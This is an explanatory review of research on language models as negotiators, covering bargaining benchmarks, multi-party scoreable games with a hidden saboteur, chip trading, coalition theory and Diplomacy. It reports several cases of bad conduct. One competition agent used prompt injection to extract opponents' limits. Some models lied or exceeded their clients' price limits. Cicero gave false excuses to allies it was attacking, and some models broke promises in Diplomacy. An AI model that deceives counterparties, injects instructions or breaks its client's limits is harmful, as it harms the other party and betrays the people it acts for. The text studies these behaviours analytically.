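As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its bid in each round by 67% of the remaining gap between the bid and its limit, while o3 raised its bid by 47% of the gap. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 100 opens with a bid of 40. At Flash's rate, its next two bids would be about 80 and 93. At o3's rate, they would be about 68 and 83. A seller facing Flash therefore soon learns that the buyer can pay a lot. Flash also bargained for the fewest rounds and walked away more often, which may be why it lost deals as well as money.

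The lesson about quick concessions applies only to buyers. As a seller, Flash closed 95% of possible deals and took a larger share than DeepSeek-V3. Holding firm also sometimes had a drawback, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was slow to concede as a seller and closed the fewest deals in that role. These are correlations, drawn from only five models that differ in many other ways. Researchers would have to vary the opening price while keeping the model the same to show that high openings cause better results.

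A model's share also depends on which opponents it meets. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a program as the opponent. They knew the program's hidden limit, urgency and attitude, and the formulas that determined when it would accept, concede or leave. A language model only put the program's moves into words.

Every model except OpenAI's old GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so the number of deals hardly distinguished them. With failed deals counted as zero, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69.4% of the available gain, Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.9% and GPT-5.5 60.6%. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most deals, 99.9%, but captured only 52.2% of the gain. For comparison, a simple program that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer captured 38.7%, and GPT-4o-mini captured 18.9%.

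The models also had to estimate the opponent's limit, urgency and attitude as they bargained. The frontier models' estimates got no more accurate over ten rounds, although each round gave them more evidence. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates but only a middling share of the gain. The researchers then gave some models the correct probabilities, calculated from the program's formulas. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap between its earnings and those of an ideal strategy. In 2023, Fan and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict an opponent's choice and then fail to act on the prediction, and models still seem to have a similar problem in bargaining.

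In some negotiations the program's wording reflected its real attitude, and in others the researchers muted these signals. All 13 models gained less when the wording was informative, even though it should help a careful listener. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overreaction by the models, which conceded too much in response to warm wording and played erratically under pressure.

### Teaching small models to haggle

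Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then practised bargaining against GPT-4.1 through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher reward.

Imitation roughly doubled the models' surplus shares, but they usually closed fewer deals. Against GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97.3% of possible deals as a seller before training and 49.3% after imitation. Reinforcement learning raised its deal rate to 99.0%, but its surplus share fell back to 40.2%, close to its level before training. The exception was the smaller model as a buyer, which bargained so poorly at first that imitation improved both its surplus share and its deal rate.

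The researchers blame the reward for the reversal. A deal within the model's limit earned a reward equal to its share of the surplus. Walking away and breaking the limit both earned nothing on this part of the reward, even when no good deal was possible, so the model had no reason to prefer walking away to a bad deal. In negotiations against o3-mini where no good deal was possible, the smaller model broke its limit as a seller 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

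This cannot be the whole explanation. After imitation, the smaller model as a buyer closed about 70% of the possible deals with GPT-4.1 and took 41% of the gain in each, or about 28% of all the gain available. After reinforcement learning, whose reward was meant to increase the model's gain, it took 20% of the gain in each deal, so it would have earned less than before even if it had closed every possible deal.

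### When price is not the only issue

Bargainers can sometimes increase the total gain as well as divide it. Suppose the seller can deliver the bicycle at a cost of 5, and delivery is worth 15 to the buyer. Including delivery raises the total gain from 40 to 50. At a price of 95 with delivery, the seller gains 95 − 60 − 5 = 30 and the buyer gains 100 + 15 − 95 = 20. Both do better than they did at 85 without delivery, but they have to discover that delivery is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

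*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models bargain, using exercises from business-school negotiation courses. In one exercise, a recruiter and a candidate negotiated several terms of a job. Twenty-three pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the highest possible joint gain on average. GPT-5 bargaining with a copy of itself achieved 96.0%, while Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0%. The researchers then added a harness that had each model track the other side's preferences and plan every round. With this help, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 90.3%, and no model did significantly worse than the students.

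Students also bargained directly against GPT-5. When they negotiated only the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain across 68 sessions. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 53.8% across 40 sessions, a lead that could be due to chance. The students had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, while GPT-5 had the planning harness. The study was announced online as *We built negotiation agents that outperform trained Yale MBAs in negotiation*, which is accurate for the price negotiation but not for the job negotiation.

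Delay can also destroy some of the joint gain. Liang and Xu compared their models with an exact benchmark, the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party's offers are best responses given its beliefs about the other, and it updates those beliefs by the rules of probability after every offer. Equilibrium bargainers would have needed 1.25 rounds on average, because a well-chosen offer soon reveals what kind of buyer the seller faces.

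Across 9,840 negotiations, the models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the highest possible joint gain, before counting the value lost to delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and in this game a deal loses value with each round. For example, if a gain of 40 shrinks by a tenth each round, it is worth 32.4 by the third. The models lost between 21% and 34% of the highest possible joint gain to delay, depending on how patient the parties were.

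That loss may overstate the practical problem, since computer programs can exchange offers in seconds. Liang and Xu describe the penalty for delay as a stress test. The extra rounds also seem to have helped the flagship models find better contracts. They took 3.25 rounds, against 2.75 for the basic models, and achieved 98.9% of the highest joint gain before the penalty for delay, compared with 91.0%.

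### Instructions, models and real goods

People who delegate bargaining to a model have to choose the model and its instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) studied instructions in *Advancing AI Negotiations* by holding a competition at MIT. Participants wrote instructions for agents that bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. The competition took place in February 2025 and involved more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

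The researchers had another model rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth. Warm agents reached more deals, and in the rental and job negotiations they earned more overall. But when they reached a deal, warm agents earned less from it, while dominant agents earned more. Warmth therefore helped by preventing failed negotiations, which may limit how far the result applies to newer models. GPT-4o-mini closed only 52% of the possible deals on TERMS-Bench, so it had more room to improve in this way than a model that already closes 99%.

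One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection (text that the receiving model treats as an instruction) to get its opponents to reveal what they were willing to offer. It then answered anything worse with "how am I supposed to do that?", a question that the negotiation author Chris Voss recommends. A human negotiator would probably have refused to reveal the figures. The tactic also left a bad impression, and the agent ranked in the bottom 12% for how its opponents felt afterwards.

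Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) examined the choice of model in bargaining over goods that people owned. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. AI agents then traded on the employees' behalf on the office messaging system, without consulting them. In the market whose deals the employees later carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

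Anthropic ran three other markets in parallel for comparison. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, this is stronger evidence that the model caused the difference than the comparisons of bargaining styles provide for style.

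The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and those made by Haiku at 4.06. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing both results, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, but there was no sign of a strong one.

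In Project Deal, Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once it adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. But when Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting, these figures accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents split the surplus. A client can give its agent a figure lower than its real loss from waiting, so the agent may bargain more patiently than the client would.

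A more capable model also doesn't always get the larger share. When Liang and Xu paired models with copies of themselves, buyers took 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen flagship was highly capable in other respects, but kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' flagships. The Project Deal result comes from two models made by the same company and may not hold between companies.

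### What should count as good bargaining?

These studies use different measures of success. A client might want the largest possible gain for itself, while a marketplace might want the largest joint gain. Both need agents that obey their clients' limits. Obeying limits is easy if the agent doesn't also have to bargain well. The simple program on TERMS-Bench never broke a rule, but it captured only 38.7% of the gain.

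Among models that bargain well, however, the choice can depend on how reliably they follow basic rules. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 took 72.1% of the gain in the deals it closed on TERMS-Bench, the highest share of any model. But it broke a basic rule in 1.33% of its negotiations, for example by naming a price beyond its client's limit. Claude Opus 4.6 took 69.9% and broke no basic rules. A firm that signs thousands of contracts could lose more from a few bad ones than it gains from slightly better prices on the rest.

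Judging an agent by its own gain also rewards behaviour that harms others. When o3 pushed GPT-4.1 into selling below its minimum price, o3's client gained less than GPT-4.1's client lost. For example, if the seller's minimum is 100 and the buyer's maximum is 60, a sale at 55 gains the buyer 5 and loses the seller 45. The buyer's client might call that good bargaining, but a market operator would not.

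Lying raises the same concern. Zhu and colleagues had a language model look for lies in the transcripts and checked its judgements against people's. Without the planning harness, the lie rate was 11.3% for Grok 4 and 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it was 6.4% when the parties bargained over several issues and 46.8% when they bargained only over price, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share. A client who expects to deal with the same supplier again, or who is legally responsible for what the agent says, may not want a share obtained by lying.

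Clients may also want things that a price limit doesn't express. One participant in Project Deal asked his agent to help colleagues try new hobbies, and said it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". An agent that sold his things for a few dollars less than it could have would get a smaller share of the surplus, but it would be doing what he asked.

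## Can models reach agreements among several parties?

Language models can often find a package that suits five or six parties, but they are less reliable at deciding whether to accept a deal. Some vote for deals that leave their own client worse off than no deal, while others reject a good deal that needed only their vote to pass.

### Scoreable games

A party's walk-away value is what it gets if there is no deal. Negotiators often call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". It sets the limits in price bargaining too, since a seller's minimum price is the one at which selling and walking away are equally good. When a deal covers several issues, no single price marks the limit, so each party needs a way to value whole packages of terms.

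Teachers of negotiation use scoreable games, in which each party has a private sheet listing how many points each option on each issue is worth to it. Suppose a company, a town and a ministry must agree on the site and budget of a new plant. Each will reject any deal worth less than 60 points to it.

| | Site A | Site B | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
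| Town | 10 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Ministry | 30 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

A party adds its points for the site to its points for the budget, which gives these totals for the four possible packages.

| | Company | Town | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, low budget | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| Site A, high budget | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Site B, low budget | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Site B, high budget | 40 | 100 | 60 |

Only site B with a low budget gives every party at least 60 points. The company gives up its preferred site, and the town gives up its preferred budget. Each gets 30 points fewer than it would from its favourite package, but 10 more than its walk-away value.

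The voting rule matters as much as the scores. If two of the three votes were enough, any of the four packages could pass, and three of them would leave somebody with less than 60 or with a poor result that the other two had imposed. That possibility makes alliances worth forming.

With four packages and every party's scores visible to all, the search is trivial. With five issues and four options for each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 packages. Five parties have 100 scores in total, and each party sees only its own 20 and has to infer the rest from what the others propose, reject and say. If nine or ten packages suit everyone and the parties have time to vote on 15, a random selection of 15 would include a suitable one only about 13% of the time.

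### The first tests

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues adapted a scoreable negotiation game to test language models. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) traces the game to HarborCo, a classroom exercise from 1985. Six parties negotiate over five issues in a building project, with 720 possible deals. After 24 turns of discussion, the project's proposer names a final deal. It succeeds if it meets the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the proposer and a funder with a veto. In the base game, 55 deals meet this condition, including 12 that meet the minimum scores of all six parties.

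GPT-4 reached a successful deal in 81% of games and a unanimous one in 33%. GPT-3.5 did so in 20% and 8%, partly because it struggled with addition. GPT-3.5 offered a package below its own party's minimum in 19% of its proposals, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4's success rate fell to 60% when its instructions didn't tell it to infer the other parties' preferences.

In these games, Abdelnabi and colleagues first instructed every agent to cooperate and to treat any deal above its minimum as better than none. They then made some agents greedy or adversarial. A greedy agent still sought a deal but put its own score first. When the proposer was greedy, GPT-4's success rate fell to 27%. An adversarial agent tried to make the talks fail. With one in the game, the rate was 63%, or 58% when the researchers gave it a particular party to isolate. Part of the drop in the adversarial games may come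 from the scoring, because a cooperative group could leave out any one of four parties, whereas a group with an adversarial agent had to satisfy all five of the others.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the tests with other models. In the base game, two open models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1 reached successful deals in 90% and 95% of games and unanimous ones in 65% and 55%. The ranking of other models depended on the game. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of games in the base game, compared with 55% for GPT-4o mini. In another game, Mistral-Small failed every time, while GPT-4o mini again succeeded 55% of the time. Each figure comes from only 20 games, so some of this variation is chance.

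Two of the original findings did not fully replicate. GPT-4o mini did best, at 65%, when the researchers removed all the optional reasoning steps, including the one about other parties' preferences. Adding an adversary with no particular target raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 55% to 90%, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B stayed at 85%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found that the original scoring code lowered the proposer's minimum by ten points, which made success easier.

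They also tested a simple program in which each party takes an earlier proposal and, without considering what the others want, changes one randomly chosen issue at a time in its own favor until the proposal meets its minimum. The program reached unanimous deals in 47% of base games, compared with 33% for GPT-4, and in 70% of games in another scenario, compared with 10% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better on five-party deals in the base game, by 81% to 63%. But if a program that ignores the other parties can do this well, success in the game is weak evidence that a model understands their interests.

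Models also found valid deals more often than they agreed on them. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) tested six-party negotiations, with 500 games per method. At least one valid deal was proposed in 97% of games, but at least five parties reached agreement in only 76%, and all six in 37%. When every agent worked from an explicit estimate of the others' preferences, the two agreement rates rose to 89% and 62%.

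### Agreements that should not have passed

In Abdelnabi and colleagues' game, a computer checks the final deal against the score sheets, so the agents don't have to vote on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a system called TASMAN, in which five parties negotiate over the 1,024 packages described above. In each round, one party proposes a package and the other four vote on it at the same time, giving public reasons. A package passes with four of the five votes, counting the proposer's own. The game ends when a package passes, or with no deal after 15 rounds.

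One of the five parties secretly wants the talks to fail. In the first scenario, a delivery company named SkyDrop wants a permit for kerbside freight hubs in Chicago. It negotiates with the city's transport department, a neighbourhood coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. The saboteur is the board, whose walk-away value is above 100, the most that any package can score. It is instructed to pass as an ordinary negotiator.

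Each scenario has between 7 and 10 packages that meet the walk-away values of all four honest parties, so there is always a deal they could all accept. SkyDrop, for instance, gets 62 points without a deal, but could score as much as 83 even if it accepted its second choice on environmental controls, which is worth 27 points instead of 44.

Sarker and colleagues first had six model configurations play 200 games each, with no memory of earlier games. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

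| Model | Games with an agreement | Agreements in which a party accepted less than its walk-away value | Games with an agreement free of that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% | 41.5% |
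| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning agreed most often but made the fewest sound agreements. An agent that votes yes to everything helps close any deal, including those its client should refuse. In the plant example, a town that voted for site A with a low budget would get 30 points instead of the 60 it could have had by walking away. That vote would still count as a success in the agreement rate.

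The parties' gains confirm this. With failed talks counted as zero, the honest parties in GPT-5.4-Mini's games without reasoning averaged 4.8 points above their walk-away values. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's games they averaged 8.6 points above, although more than half of those games ended with no deal. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often reached agreement, voted soundly and gained 17.5 points, so a high agreement rate can reflect either good negotiating or a readiness to accept poor deals.

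A test can catch this error more directly by including negotiations that should end without a deal, as Bergemann and colleagues did for two-party bargaining. Every TASMAN game contains a deal worth making, so an agent that would accept anything can be identified only from the individual votes.

### Knowing who the saboteur is

Sarker and colleagues then tested whether agents could learn from experience whom to trust. They focused on the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which kept to their walk-away values but could still have reached more agreements. The same five parties played 20 different games in a row. From one game to the next, each agent carried over only a private trust score for each of the others. The scores ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5.

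The researchers compared three ways of updating the scores. The first is the beta reputation system, an established method for rating traders. After each game, the model counts each party's acts of good and bad faith, such as keeping or breaking a commitment, and ordinary code calculates the trust score. If *g* and *b* are the accumulated good and bad evidence, the score is (*g* + 1)/(*g* + *b* + 2). Each game with any evidence adds one unit, divided between *g* and *b* in proportion to the counts, and older evidence loses a tenth of its weight with every game. A party with three good acts and one bad one in the first game would rise from 0.5 to 1.75/3, or about 0.58.

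In the second method, the model follows a rubric. It calculates five measures of obstruction, such as how often a party's vote was one of exactly two rejections that blocked a proposal, and decides how to weight them. In the third, free-form method, the model chooses its own criteria. Both methods set the new trust score at 70% of the old one plus 30% of the model's score for the latest game.

Honest agents identified the saboteur quickly with all three methods. By the fifth game, they gave it their lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. For Gemini, free-form judgement worked best, followed by the beta reputation system and then the rubric. For Grok, the order was reversed.

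Yet knowing who the saboteur was did not, by itself, produce more deals. Agents that saw their trust scores but got no advice on using them did not reach agreement significantly more often than agents with no scores. The researchers then added advice to the instructions, telling agents that a tolerable deal backed by trusted parties is probably close to the best available. They also explained that a package can survive only one rejection, so if one party always refuses, a proposer should try to satisfy everybody else.

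With this advice and free-form trust, Grok's agreement rate rose from 41.5% to 53.5% in the main set of games. In a second set, with different scores and fewer stubborn parties, it rose from 45.5% to 68.5%. Gemini's agreement rate did not rise significantly in the main set and rose by at most 16 percentage points in the second.

The advice seems to need accurate trust scores to work. To test whether it simply encouraged agents to settle, Sarker and colleagues gave the same advice to agents whose scores stayed at 0.5 or changed at random. Neither version raised agreement significantly above the level without trust.

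Advised agents might also have formed better judgements of one another. To test this, the researchers gave advised Grok agents the unchanged trust scores that unadvised Grok agents had formed. In the second set of games, agreement rose by between 16.5 and 30.5 points, about as much as when advised agents formed their own scores. Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing trust scores, under any instructions, minus the rate it actually reaches. Since nobody can try every possible instruction, the experiment gives only a minimum for the gap.

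That minimum is well established for only one model in one set of games. In the main set, the same experiment raised Grok's agreement rate by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance, and the researchers did not run it with Gemini. The largest gain, 30.5 points, started from the 35.5% agreement rate of Grok agents given unexplained scores from the beta reputation system. That rate was ten points lower than with no scores, so part of the gain only reversed this drop.

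A proposal can pass with one rejection, but the saboteur nearly always casts it, so every honest party has to accept. In about 90% of the main-set games that Gemini agents with trust scores did not settle, at least one proposal would have met every honest party's walk-away value but failed because one honest agent, as well as the saboteur, rejected it. For Grok, the figure was up to 48%. The honest agent that voted no usually knew who the saboteur was, but its private reasoning showed in only 0.8% of cases that it recognised its own vote would therefore be decisive.

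Holding out for a better deal can be sensible. One agent rejected a package worth 77 points in the hope of getting one worth 92. If it would score 67 without a deal, holding out would raise its expected score only if it had more than a 40% chance of getting the better package, because 0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 67 = 77. An agent that overlooks the saboteur's vote will overestimate that chance.

The agents who held out were also roughly following their instructions. In the main set, two of the four honest parties were told to bargain hard and to reject packages only slightly better than walking away, unless they had strong evidence that the others would give no more. The low agreement rates therefore reflect these instructions as well as any weakness in reasoning. However, the instructions did not require agents to ignore the evidence about the saboteur, and Gemini ignored or set aside its trust scores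 in its reasoning for 74% to 94% of its deciding rejections.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found a similar gap without any saboteur. Agents that knew their partner's preferences described them accurately but did not reliably get better deals. The later discussion of models' failures covers why they leave such knowledge unused. The TASMAN models were mostly small, fast versions, and none of the studies of multi-party agreement described here tested a GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 model.

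### Similar gains from different behaviour

In trading, the parties can settle things one exchange at a time. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with language models and a purpose-built program in a three-player game. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns to offer some chips of one colour for some of another, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade. After nine turns, each person was paid the increase in the value of their chips in real money.

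Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If the first player trades a blue chip for one of the second player's green chips, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40.

The program was a Bayesian agent, meaning that it kept a probability for each set of values the others might have and updated them after every response. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024 and long since replaced. People played only with people, and each kind of agent played only with its own kind. All of them started from the same positions. These are the averages for the game with three colours. The last two columns cover accepted trades only.

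| Players | Share of the highest possible joint gain | Chips offered per chip requested | Proposer's gain per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.77 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | 0.94 | $3.17 |

GPT-4o traded as well as people did when judged by joint gain alone. But people mostly offered about one chip for one chip, while GPT-4o gave away nearly two for each one it received. Joint gain doesn't show this difference because it doesn't measure how the gain is divided. If the player in the example sells two blue chips for one green chip, the seller gains only $0.10 and the buyer gains $1.30. The total is $1.40, the same as if the seller had received two green chips.

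Generosity could also hurt players in later rounds, because a player who committed chips to an early trade might not have them when a better offer arrived. In one game, a player accepted nine blue chips for nine red ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, somebody offered ten for ten, which would have been worth $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues call this forced regret, and found that GPT-4o's readiness to make acceptable offers led to a lot of it. By contrast, about 90% of the offers from two newer small models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, swapped a single chip for a single chip, and these models captured less of the joint gain than people did.

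The Bayesian agents did better partly because they traded with copies of themselves. They assume that others will accept any trade that benefits them, which is true of those copies. The people in the study said they cared about fairness, and might have refused offers so favourable to the proposer. GPT-4o recovered as a receiver what it gave away as a proposer, because its partners were just as generous. Qian and colleagues did not mix the groups, but they expect that people who realise they are trading with a generous model may start to bargain harder.

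## Can models form, keep and break alliances?

Language models can negotiate alliances, and they often break their promises to allies. There is much less evidence that they understand which partners they need or which will stay loyal. In several experiments, part of the behaviour credited to the models came from the researchers' instructions or starting conditions. None of the studies of Diplomacy, committee votes or coalition talks described here tested a GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 model.

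### Why no majority is safe

Suppose three parties, A, B and C, must divide 100 by majority vote. A and B agree on 50, 50, 0, which leaves C with nothing. C can then propose 60, 0, 40, which wins because both A and C prefer it. B can respond with 0, 50, 50, which C prefers to its 40. A can then make a better offer to B or C, and so on.

A coalition is a group of parties that act together to secure an outcome. The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition could improve on for all its members by acting on its own. In this game the core is empty. Any two parties can secure the whole 100, so a division is in the core only if every pair gets at least 100 between them. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to at least 300, but they always add up to 200 because each party belongs to two pairs.

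A will always take C's offer of 60 over the 50 it has with B if it looks only at the next offer, but it may refuse if it looks further ahead. Once A has left B, B could win C over with a better offer, and A would end up with nothing. A therefore has to judge how long C's promise will last as well as how much it is worth.

A party also has to know whose votes it needs. A party is pivotal if a coalition wins with it and loses without it. Its number of votes can be a poor guide to how often it is pivotal. Suppose three parties hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a majority takes 51. The largest party can win with either of the others, but those two cannot win together, so the party with 49 votes is no more useful as a partner than the party with 1. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes two common measures of this kind of power. The Shapley value is the average of what a party adds when it joins a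 coalition, with the parties joining in random order. In this example, the largest party completes the majority in four of the six possible orders, and each of the others does so in one. The Banzhaf value instead gives every coalition equal weight.

The share a player will accept in return for a vote depends on what that player expects to get if the proposal fails. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) gives an example in which Alice makes the first proposal and Bob the second. If Alice's proposal failed, Bob would take everything with Alice's support. Carol would get nothing in that round, so she gains nothing by refusing Alice, and Alice can take everything with Carol's vote. In laboratory games with people, splits became more equal as the bargaining became more complex, apparently because proposers had more trouble finding and exploiting the weak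 partner. An equal split between language models could likewise result from confusion about who is weak rather than concern for fairness.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 agents formed stable groups in 73.2% of trials when a prompt led them through the costs and benefits of each group. But by the study's own formula, each agent earns between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, less than 0.20 in any pair, and even less in larger groups, so every agent should have left every group. The researchers tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so the 73.2% mainly reflects how consistently the agents answered.

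### Diplomacy and Cicero

Researchers have mostly studied alliances through Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European power. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) summarises the rules. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centres, which determine how many armies and fleets a player can keep. A player who captures 18 centres wins. In each round the players negotiate, usually in private, and then all submit their orders at the same time, which don't have to match what they promised.

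All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province normally needs support from a second unit, which may belong to an ally. Players therefore need one another to advance. But only one player can reach the 18 centres needed to win, so a player who helps an ally too much may help that ally win.

In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. It combined a language model with a separate planning system that chose the moves, and Meta trained it extensively on games between people. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues that attributes Cicero's success mainly to its strategy rather than its communication. Cicero's results are therefore weak evidence that a language model can reason about alliances by itself.

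In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes how it betrayed people. Its messages generally matched its plans, since players who lie lose the trust they need later. When it planned to attack an ally, it drafted honest messages, but a filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt its position, so the ally stopped hearing from it. In the next round, Cicero often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. People usually accepted this excuse the first time, and Zijlstra presumes Cicero had learned it from human games.

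A program can also form and break an alliance without language. Meta's Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy that forbids messages. In one game with Zijlstra, who was playing Austria, it moved into one of his home provinces and then repeatedly ordered its units to support his for no tactical reason. When he took this as an offer to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus attacked at once.

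### Ordinary language models play the full game

Duffy and colleagues built a harness in 2025 that lets any language model play Diplomacy without special training. It turns the board into text, carries the model's private diary from one round to the next, and substitutes a default order if the model keeps giving invalid ones. In the main comparison, each model played France in 20 games, while Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, played the other six powers. The players exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and the games ended no later than the game year 1925.

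The score adds years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K2 (40.6), Gemini 2.5 Flash (39.5), o4-mini (39.1) and Llama 4 Maverick (39.0). The margins of error for these five overlap. Mistral-Small scored 31.1, and Google's Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4. Surviving until 1925 is worth 25 points, so the strongest models earned about 16 points beyond survival and the weakest about 4.

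These scores reflect tactics as well as diplomacy. When Duffy and colleagues banned messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points. With messages allowed, it led by only 0.65 points, which could be due to chance. The other powers rated their relations with o3 highly even when it had a large army, and the researchers suggest that these relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

### Broken promises

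Duffy and colleagues also checked whether four models kept their promises when playing as France, over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in each round's messages, and another compared them with the orders that followed. The table gives the percentage of promises broken.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |
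| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |

All four models broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to join an attack or support a unit. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as an emerging understanding of strategic cost, in which models keep the promises that restrict them least, but the scoring could explain it more simply. A failure to act counted as a broken promise, and many models, especially the smaller ones, ordered their units to stay put more than half the time. Staying put keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise of support. The game also rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid, so a model could be scored as breaking a promise because it got the notation wrong. The first judge's instructions also counted phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as possible promises.

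The defence and neutrality columns are better evidence of betrayal, because breaking a non-aggression pact usually takes a deliberate attack. The models differ widely here, with Kimi K2 breaking 49% of its defence promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash breaking 19%. Even these figures are rough, because the GPT-4o judges agreed with one another 84% of the time in a check on 50 messages, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

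Two games suggest that Kimi K2 misjudged its partners as well as betraying them. Playing France against Devstral-Small's Italy, it demanded that Italy withdraw its armies, then invaded later even though Italy had complied. Playing Turkey against o3's Russia, it gave up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, although it could have defended its position. Russia then moved on Ankara, and Turkey had lost its last supply centre by autumn 1905. Duffy and colleagues attribute the difference in Kimi K2's behaviour to the opponent's strength, but with only one game of each kind, it could equally reflect the different positions on the board.

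### Did the strategy emerge by itself?

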